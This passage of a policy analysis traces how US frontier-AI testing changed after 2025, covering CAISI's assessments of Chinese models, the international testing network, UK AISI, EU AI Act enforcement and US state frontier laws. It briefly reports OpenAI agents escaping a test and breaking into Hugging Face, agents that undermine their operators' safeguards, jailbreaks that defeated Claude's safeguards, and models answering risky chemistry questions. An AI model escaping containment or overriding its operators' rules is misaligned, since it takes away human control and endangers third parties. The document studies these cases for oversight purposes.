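Government testing of frontier models relied on the United States more than almost any other part of the network did, so damage from the reversal should be easiest to see here. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency NIST, and its British counterpart, UK AISI, did most of this testing in 2024. Both were still testing frontier models in 2026. By then the American office had changed its name twice, had a narrower list of harms to test for, and was under pressure to tell the public less about its findings.

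### The American office before its renaming

US AISI outlasted Biden's AI order, but no act of Congress defined its work or required anyone to keep it open. Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on it in 2024. A Secretary of Commerce could therefore rename the office or change its mission without congressional approval.

US AISI's access to models depended on the companies. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily agreed to let it examine major new models before and after public release, and to work with it on ways to measure and reduce risks.

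They led to two published tests in 2024, which are the baseline for judging whether testing continued. Both were carried out jointly with UK AISI, the first on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the second on OpenAI's o1. The testers measured how much each model could help with biology, cyberattacks and software development. They also tried publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) on the Claude model, and in most cases the jailbreaks worked. The testers had access before release, but both reports came out after the models were on the market, and there is no sign that the results delayed either release.

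In February 2025, US AISI looked likely to lose much of its staff. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left early that month, and none of its experts went to Paris with Vice President Vance. News reports then said that NIST was preparing to dismiss up to 500 probationary employees, mostly recent hires. Because US AISI was little more than a year old, such a cut would have hit it harder than older parts of the agency. NIST dismissed only dozens of people, and the institute went on testing. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that US AISI and UK AISI had jointly tested Claude Opus 4 before its release.

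Wired reported in March 2025, before the office was renamed, that NIST had sent its outside research partners a new agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness. In it, NIST asked them to prioritize reducing ideological bias.

### The mandate of June 2025

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned US AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. This was an odd way to describe an office that had no power to regulate or censor anyone. The tasks he then listed for CAISI were more sober and focused mainly on national security.

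The table compares those tasks with what US AISI had been doing in 2024.

| Task | US AISI in 2024 | CAISI from June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing American models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers | Kept |
| Harms to look for | National security, public safety and effects on people's rights | "Demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons | Narrowed |
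| Guidance for developers | Draft guidelines on preventing misuse of powerful models | Best practices for security, and help with voluntary industry standards | Kept, with more stress on security |
| Work with defense and intelligence agencies | A joint task force on national security testing, from November 2024 | Joint evaluations and methods | Kept |
| Contact with industry | A consortium of companies and researchers | Industry's main contact in government for testing | Strengthened |
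| Foreign models | Not a stated task | Assess adversaries' models for ability, hidden "backdoors" and foreign influence, and track who uses them | Added |
| International work | Lead the testing institutes' network and develop shared methods | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and secure American dominance of standards | Largely replaced |

The new mandate left out AI's effects on rights and society. It also did not mention the danger that a model might act against its operators' wishes, which had been a central concern in the field for years. Because the mandate introduced its examples with "such as", CAISI could still study that danger, and by October 2026 it was writing guidance on it.

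The international task changed most. US AISI had worked with other governments toward a common technical approach. Lutnick asked CAISI to defend American companies against those governments' rules while it remained in a group it had founded with some of them. The two roles are compatible as long as the group works only on measurement methods, which gives an official who holds both a reason to keep the group from making rules.

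### What CAISI tested and published

NIST's list of the office's work shows no break after the renaming. CAISI published five main assessments between September 2025 and July 2026:

- Its first covered several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in September 2025.
- In December 2025 came Kimi K2 Thinking, made by Moonshot AI in Beijing. CAISI (2025) judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind leading American ones. When testers asked it questions in Chinese, its answers matched about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points, compared with 7 percent in English.
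- In May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.
- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 17 July, covered what was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Its general abilities were similar to those of a leading American model from December 2025, and its hacking abilities to those of one from February 2026. It did not refuse any of the requests to develop software exploits as an agent, though it turned down most openly malicious ones.
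- On 23 July came Moonshot's next model, in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 got to step 17 of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. But it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

To compare models across many benchmarks, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the gap between the two determines the model's chance of solving the task. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about fourteen times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would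 succeed about 93 percent of the time.

The DeepSeek assessment also shows why independent testing is worth funding. DeepSeek's own results put its model about two months behind the leading American ones. When CAISI added tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including two that developers could not have fully seen in advance, it estimated the gap at eight months. A company can choose benchmarks on which its model does well, and public test questions may have been in the model's training data. CAISI chose its tests beforehand, so it could not pick them to produce a wide gap.

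All five assessments were of Chinese models, which follows from the June 2025 mandate. Some of the content reads more like market research than safety testing. The Kimi K2 evaluation, for example, included the model's download figures. CAISI seems to have published no separate assessment of an American model, whereas both tests that US AISI published in 2024 were of American models.

CAISI was nevertheless still testing American models. For comparison in the GLM-5.2 report, it ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards, the filters around a model that block dangerous requests, switched off. Ordinary customers cannot remove these filters, so the developers must have given CAISI special access, at least as much as the 2024 tests are known to have involved. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Mythos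 Preview scored 57 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent.

OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, so OpenAI had good reason to fix them quickly. A finding that called for delaying the product or making it less capable would have tested OpenAI's cooperation more.

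The rest of CAISI's output was about methods. It published work on the statistics of model evaluations and on monitoring AI systems after release. It signed an agreement to help the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, evaluate AI before purchase. It also began an initiative on standards for AI agents. Most of this attracted little attention, but other testing institutes used some of it.

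### The state of the office in late 2026

CAISI's difficulties in 2026 began as its work was expanding. On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for security tests before releasing them. Within a week, the announcement had disappeared from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Its removal did not by itself cancel the agreements.

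White House officials told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on frontier AI, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. After Trump signed the order on 2 June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. CAISI kept testing models internally.

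If that account is right, the halt was either partial or temporary, because the assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared the following month. The public evidence does not show whether officials lifted the halt or made an exception for Chinese models, where publication embarrassed a competitor rather than an American company.

In November 2026, the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the office had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why. This fits the record of model assessments, the latest of which appears to be the one of Kimi K3, last updated by NIST on 12 August. But the claim that the office stopped publishing is too broad to cover all of its work.

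By then the office had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". It did not have a permanent director:

- Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over in April 2026 and left within days. The White House asked him to resign after it learned where he had worked, according to a Washington Post report that MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time.
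- His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The department did not give a reason, but an official told reporters that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary, as Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports.
- NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has led the office since then on top of his main job.

Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the office's leaders to report to it informally. The claim rests on their word, and the White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the office. Some critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the office more money and influence. Both could be right, because an office that answers to the White House is more likely to get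 its warnings to people who can act on them, but less likely to publish warnings those people would prefer to ignore.

The office's budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. The reversal did not cause this gap, because Congress had also allowed $10 million in 2024. The Trump administration gave the office many more tasks without increasing its budget.

Two publications from October 2026 show that work continued. The first was a set of ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI models, which CAISSI wrote with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. According to ExecutiveGov, the practices address AI agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' rules and safeguards. They cover five phases, from preparing for an incident to reporting it. Under the practices, developers should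 watch for unexpected activity, stop unwanted behavior, and confirm that they have contained the agents before letting them resume work. They should also notify the government, though they are not required to. NIST presented the practices as a step toward the incident response that the AI Action Plan had called for.

The second was DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI built with the office under an agreement from February 2025, one month into Trump's term. Its 600 questions, such as how to carry out a chemical synthesis, have answers that could serve good or harmful purposes. Older tests mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to detect. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models. On average, they answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered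 about two-thirds. Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern.

Scale, rather than CAISSI, published those results. A private partner can evidently still report on how frontier models behave, but a company that sells testing services to AI developers and governments is less independent than a public laboratory should be.

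The following table summarizes the position in November 2026.

| Activity | Status |
|---|---|
| Testing American frontier models | Continued under voluntary agreements, at a level outsiders cannot measure |
| Publishing separate assessments of American models | Apparently none since December 2024 |
| Publishing assessments of Chinese models | Continued until July 2026, then apparently stopped |
| Guidance, standards and test methods | Continued |
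| Work on rights and wider social harms | Dropped from the mandate in June 2025 |
| Chairing the testing institutes' network | Passed to Britain in a changed form in December 2025 |

### The testing institutes' network

US AISI convened the network of testing institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten members come from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities: research on advanced AI, common practices for testing, shared ways of interpreting the results, and help for countries with less expertise. The statement qualified most of this with the words "as appropriate", and it made joint testing optional by using the word "may".

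The group's members carried out joint exercises. The first accompanied the founding meeting, the second, in early 2025, tested how models behave in different languages, and the third, in the summer of 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the part of the third exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cyberattacks. The published account names participants from every member except the United States, which chaired the ten-member group.

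These exercises were mainly meant to improve testing methods. Institutes ran the same tests on the same models and discussed why their results differed, for instance because a grader missed a harmful answer in a language it handled badly. This makes later tests more reliable, but it differs from testing an unreleased frontier model for dangerous capabilities. Only the American and British institutes had published joint tests of that second kind.

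In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference. They dropped "safety" from the group's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took the new role of coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a new focus on the science of measurement and still listed the United States as a member. It did not explain why the members dropped the old name. The new name was easier for an American official to defend in Washington, and the change may have been necessary to keep the United States in the group.

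According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, the members agreed in San Diego that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, state how uncertain the results are, and consider how a model performs in different languages. They had not agreed on how much to publish when a detailed report could help someone misuse a model, or on how to test a complete AI product instead of the model inside it.

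A government could accept all the agreed points without believing that any AI model is dangerous. The points still have some practical value. If one institute gives a model ten attempts at a task and another gives it one, their scores are not comparable, and a developer can quote whichever score it prefers.

The group met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance document. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document covers how to choose benchmarks, keep evaluations comparable and get the best performance out of a model. It is written for third-party evaluators (outside organizations that test AI models) and builds mainly on a NIST publication. American technical work thus continued to shape the group's work after the United States gave up leading it.

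The members kept meeting and finished more shared guidance than they had under an American chair. However, they shifted their focus from the risks of advanced AI toward the quality of measurement, and from what governments should test toward advice for others who do the testing. It is hard to tell how much of this shift was due to the US government. A group of technical offices with no charter or common budget might have focused on methods anyway, because its members could agree on them.

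### What Britain took on

Britain had been testing frontier models for longer than the United States and with more money. Its institute grew out of a £100 million government task force set up in 2023. The institute had more than a hundred technical staff by 2025, and its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published that December, drew on tests of more than thirty models. Britain was therefore already doing a lot of testing before January 2025, and most of its work does not count as filling a gap that the United States left.

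The British institute also changed its name and narrowed its work four months before the American one did. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

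The institute had concentrated on extreme risks since 2023, so the announcement changed its public image more than its work. The timing suggests that Britain wanted to please the new American government, but if Washington did influence the decision, it mostly reinforced this existing focus.

After the reversal, UK AISI took over coordination of the testing institutes' network and the drafting that came with it. It also kept working with the American institute, and their joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out a week after the model did. That assessment is the clearest evidence that the most important working relationship in government testing survived. The relationship continued after both institutes had changed their names and through the American institute's change of directors that same week.

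UK AISI can replace American money, staff and published research fairly easily, because the sums are small and the methods are public, but it cannot replace Washington's legal power over American developers. It has access to unreleased American models because their developers allow it. Parliament could require tests before a model goes on sale in Britain, but it had not done so, and a developer could respond by releasing the model everywhere else first.

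### Was the testing absorbed?

The United States never stopped testing frontier models, so the policy reversal disrupted this core work less than the events of early 2025 suggested. Testers appear to have kept at least the level of access they had in 2024. In 2026 they had versions of leading American models without their outer safeguards, and three more developers had agreed to take part. There is much less evidence about the timing of tests. The known cases of testing before release include Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but neither government regularly publishes a list of which models it tested, when it received them, or how long it had them. Outsiders might therefore not notice if testers' access were cut from a month to three days, which would be a serious loss.

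Britain and the other members took over the American role in running the network of testing institutes, without much trouble judging by its meetings and documents. This was easier than it may appear because the United States stayed a member and let others use its technical work.

Nobody fully replaced the American government's regular public reporting on American models, which had barely begun in 2024 and then stopped, or government testing for harms outside national security. The American and British institutes both moved away from such testing, and the smaller institutes, which were more interested in languages and cultural differences, lacked the same access to frontier developers.

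These results support the administration's account more than the pessimists expected, at least on testing. They also support the skeptics' point about how little testing there was in 2024. Two published reports are a low baseline, and an office with the same $10 million could match it and still be inadequate. Models had become far more capable in the meantime, so testing that stayed at its 2024 level would have fallen behind.

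### Testing without the power to act

A test restrains a developer only if someone can act on the result. In 2024, neither US AISI nor UK AISI could block a release or order a change to a model, and neither is known to have delayed a model in the four months between the first pre-release test and Trump's return. The reversal therefore did not remove these powers, which CAISI and UK AISI still lack.

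The Kimi K3 assessment shows the limits of testing alone. UK AISI and CAISI published it on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the model's weights. They found that the model's safeguards did not prevent attempts at offensive cyber operations, and that the model could sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network without human help. Once the weights were public, users could remove the remaining safeguards. The two governments could warn defenders but had no authority over Moonshot, which is based in Beijing.

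France's testing institute wrote a short piece to accompany the Seoul guidance on what evaluators should do when time and money are short. It recommended first identifying the decision a test will inform, who will make that decision, and which results would change it. Most members of the testing institutes' network would struggle to follow this advice for a frontier model, because only the developer has a decision to make.

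The American government showed in 2026 that it could restrict access to frontier models, but it acted from outside CAISI, its testing office. In June the Commerce Department, citing national security, made Anthropic block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's strongest models, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Lutnick lifted the restriction almost three weeks later and said that Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. NDTV also reports that the White House left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a new program for coordinating reports of software flaws across federal agencies.

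It is unclear what part, if any, CAISI's tests played in the decision on Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that five Democratic senators complained in August that the government was restricting models through an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach". They asked for a public process based on a law. The administration later declined to release key documents about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

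The order applied to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Unless officials made an exception for allied governments, it shut UK AISI's testers out of the two models while it lasted. The institute's access to American models therefore depends on the US government's permission as well as the companies' goodwill.

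## Whether other governments kept their rules

The testing institutes could not compel frontier developers to do anything, but a few governments outside Washington had passed or promised laws that could. In the two years after January 2025, most of these governments kept their rules for frontier models or added new ones. Several postponed or weakened rules for other AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and Britain never introduced the frontier law it had promised.

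### Europe's abandoned liability directive

The first European retreat came on 11 February 2025, the day Vice President Vance spoke in Paris, when the European Commission adopted a work program that listed its proposed AI Liability Directive for withdrawal. The Commission had proposed the directive in 2022 to help people sue when an AI system harmed them. Victims often struggle to prove what went wrong because the company holds the evidence. Under the directive, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about certain systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm.

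Datta and Hartmann (2025), in *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*, presented the withdrawal and Vance's attack as connected. They reported that the Commission added the directive to its list of withdrawals in the final version of the program, which suggests a late decision. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* quotes the Commission's own explanation, that there was "no foreseeable agreement" on the text.

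That disagreement began before the second Trump administration. According to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, the Commission sent an updated text to Parliament and the member states in July 2024 despite early resistance. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, worried that the directive overlapped with new product liability rules, but thought those rules left enough gaps to justify continuing work on it. The EU adopted the product rules that October, and they cover defective software, including AI, so victims still had some protection when the Commission gave up on the directive.

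Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) concludes that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but that the proposal's prospects were poor before the summit. That seems right, because a speech given on the day of the withdrawal is unlikely to have caused it. The new administration's first three weeks may, however, have made the Commission less willing to keep working on a stalled proposal.

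### Europe's rules for frontier models

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, and for particular uses of AI. The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce severe risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, the date legislators had chosen in 2024.

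The Act states the duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, work began in October 2024 and went through three drafts before the final version of July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, perhaps five to fifteen companies worldwide.

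A company that refuses to sign the code still has to obey the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that such a company must show compliance in some other way. Signing makes compliance easier to show, because the Commission then focuses on whether the company is following the code.

In April 2025, while experts were still drafting the EU's AI code, the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to it. Most American developers signed it anyway. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 initial signatories. The European Commission's list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral, but no leading Chinese developer.

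Meta refused to sign the code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta had been at odds with European regulators for years and had withheld some new models from the EU in July 2024. xAI signed only the safety chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported, and objected to the copyright provisions in particular. The safety chapter, which matters most for dangerous models, therefore had somewhat wider support than the code as a whole.

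In 2026, the EU amended the Act to remove the Commission's power to formally approve the code and give it general validity throughout the EU. The Commission had never used that power, and the duties themselves stayed the same.

#### The first use of enforcement powers

In the first year of these duties, the Commission could not punish a developer that ignored them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €50 billion in annual sales could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion.

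The Commission's AI Office first used its powers before the end of the month, when it sent companies formal questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to more than thirty companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The other, on safety, asked how developers protect their models, use outside evaluators, and monitor models already on the market. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then.

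The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had reported similar incidents. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible, and what the companies had changed afterwards. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. But she also said officials lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

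The Act may not cover such incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether it does. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they begin to apply if a model escapes and affects the European market. If the lawyers on the other side are right, the Act may not cover some of the most worrying incidents.

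By late November the Commission had announced neither an investigation nor a fine, though some news reports called its questions an investigation. Virkkunen described the questions as a first step and said investigations were possible. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter in which three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked the Commission to go further. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers say about their own models, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

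### The European delay for other AI

The EU did weaken its rules for particular uses of AI. The Act calls a system "high-risk" if it could seriously affect people's safety or rights, for example by sorting job applicants, assessing credit or helping to control a medical device. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them to 2 December 2027. The law also postponed the duties for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, from August 2027 to August 2028.

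The delay will have effects after 2027 because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin falls under them only if its design later changes significantly (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). A company could therefore launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same version without ever meeting the requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

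The Omnibus also took most AI in machinery out of the Act's direct reach and relaxed a duty to train staff. But it tightened other rules, and banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office inspection powers and sole responsibility for supervising many products that developers build on their own general-purpose models. This probably strengthened supervision of companies such as OpenAI and Google.

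The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards, which would tell companies how to comply, and to delays in setting up the national authorities that would supervise them. Both problems were real, and the standards bodies had missed the April 2025 deadline that the Commission set when it requested the standards in 2023.

The history of the text supports this explanation. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission originally proposed starting the duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. If the Commission had cared only about pleasing Washington, it would have had little reason to tie the start to the readiness of standards.

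The other motive, which officials stated openly, was competitiveness. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release of 29 June 2026, traces the law to October 2024, when European leaders asked for action on two reports by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi about Europe's weak economic performance. On 8 November, three days after the American election, the leaders called for a "simplification revolution", but the October request and both reports came before the election.

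### American pressure on the EU

The United States pressed the EU directly as well as by example. In February 2025, Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and rules harmed American companies. In a joint statement that August, the EU and the United States agreed to deal with "unjustified digital trade barriers" but did not mention the AI Act. In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European ministers they should reconsider their digital rules if they wanted lower tariffs on steel and aluminum.

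The Commission's change of position closely fits this timetable. In July 2025 a spokesman ruled out any pause in the AI Act, but four months later, after the trade deal, the Commission proposed one. European companies were lobbying too, and in early July more than forty of them, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML, and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. Lutnick made his demand a few days after the Commission published its proposal, so this particular demand cannot have caused it.

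The EU's choice of which duties to delay is better evidence of its reasons than the timetable is. If American pressure had been the main cause, the obvious duties to postpone would have been those on frontier developers, because most of them are American and Washington had objected to the code. Instead, those duties began on time, and so did the power to fine. The delay helps anyone who sells high-risk systems, including American software companies, but it also helps many European banks, manufacturers and start-ups. American pressure may have made the delay easier to agree on, but the result looks more like a response to European business.

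### Britain, South Korea, Japan and Canada

Britain is the clearest case of a government holding back a law on frontier AI after the reversal. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised legislation for the developers of the most powerful models. In November, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle said the law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding, which would have given UK AISI the legal backing it lacked. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration. Ministers later spoke of a broader bill that would also cover copyright, but by late 2026 they had not introduced one.

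The Guardian's account is believable because it embarrasses the government and matches Britain's other efforts to stay on good terms with Washington. Ministers also had domestic reasons to hesitate. They had made economic growth their main goal and were already publicly fighting musicians and writers over whether AI companies could train models on copyrighted work. Even so, American policy probably mattered more in Britain than in any other country whose laws this section compares.

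South Korea made its main decision before the reversal. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026 as planned. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks, and large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year so that companies could adjust. This softened the law only slightly, because the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

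Japan chose a light approach at about the same time. In December 2024 a government panel published a draft report that favored existing laws and voluntary action over new penalties. Parliament passed an AI promotion law along these lines in May 2025. It allows the government to investigate serious problems and advise companies, but not to fine them. The draft came out after the American election, so the panel may have been anticipating Trump's policies. Still, Japan had relied on voluntary guidance for years, and its government had already lost its majority.

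Canada's AI bill lapsed two weeks before Trump took office. The government had introduced it in 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill, and it was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament, which ended all unfinished bills. He did this because he was resigning, not because of AI. The next government chose not to revive the bill, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he would put less emphasis on regulation.

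The United States may have influenced that later choice, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for another Canadian decision from the same month. In June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's tax on digital services. Canada scrapped the tax two days later, and both governments said it did so to restart the talks. No comparable exchange over the AI bill is known.

### Frontier laws in American states

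The strongest response to the federal retreat came from inside the United States. In September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the first state law written specifically for frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act followed in December.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
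| What they must publish | A plan for managing catastrophic risks | A plan for managing catastrophic risks |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Both states use the computing threshold from Biden's order, and they restored part of what Trump had revoked. California requires large developers to tell its emergency services office about their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including unreleased ones. It also protects employees who report dangers. Illinois took up the same subject in a bill, SB 315.

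Neither law lets officials stop a release, and the fines are small for companies of this size. Both states considered stricter versions. Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, four months before the reversal. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated lower fines and removed the ban. Industry opposition weakened frontier rules both before and after Trump returned, but the states ended up with more rules than they had in 2024.

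Federal inaction was one reason for these laws. Hochul said that New York and California were setting a common standard while the federal government lagged behind. This was a kind of absorption, although mostly by American states rather than the network's other members.

Federal pressure did stop one state. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a bill that used the same 10^26 threshold and required public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that on 12 February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. Fiefia has since unseated a state senator and plans to bring the bill back.

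Colorado weakened a different kind of law. Its 2024 AI Act dealt with high-risk decisions about people, much like the postponed part of the EU Act. xAI and the Justice Department both challenged it in court. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notifying people. The lawsuits added to existing pressure. When Polis signed the original law, eight months before Trump's inauguration, he publicly expressed misgivings about its effect on innovation.

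### The attempts to block state laws

The Trump administration and its allies in Congress tried to use preemption, which means overriding state law with federal law, to stop states from regulating AI. Their first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which House Republicans put into a large budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off certain federal broadband funds to states with "onerous" laws. It could not cancel a state law by itself, since that takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's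 where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency had no authority to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Congress returned to the subject in June 2026 with a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have blocked only state laws on AI development, but these include the frontier laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft.

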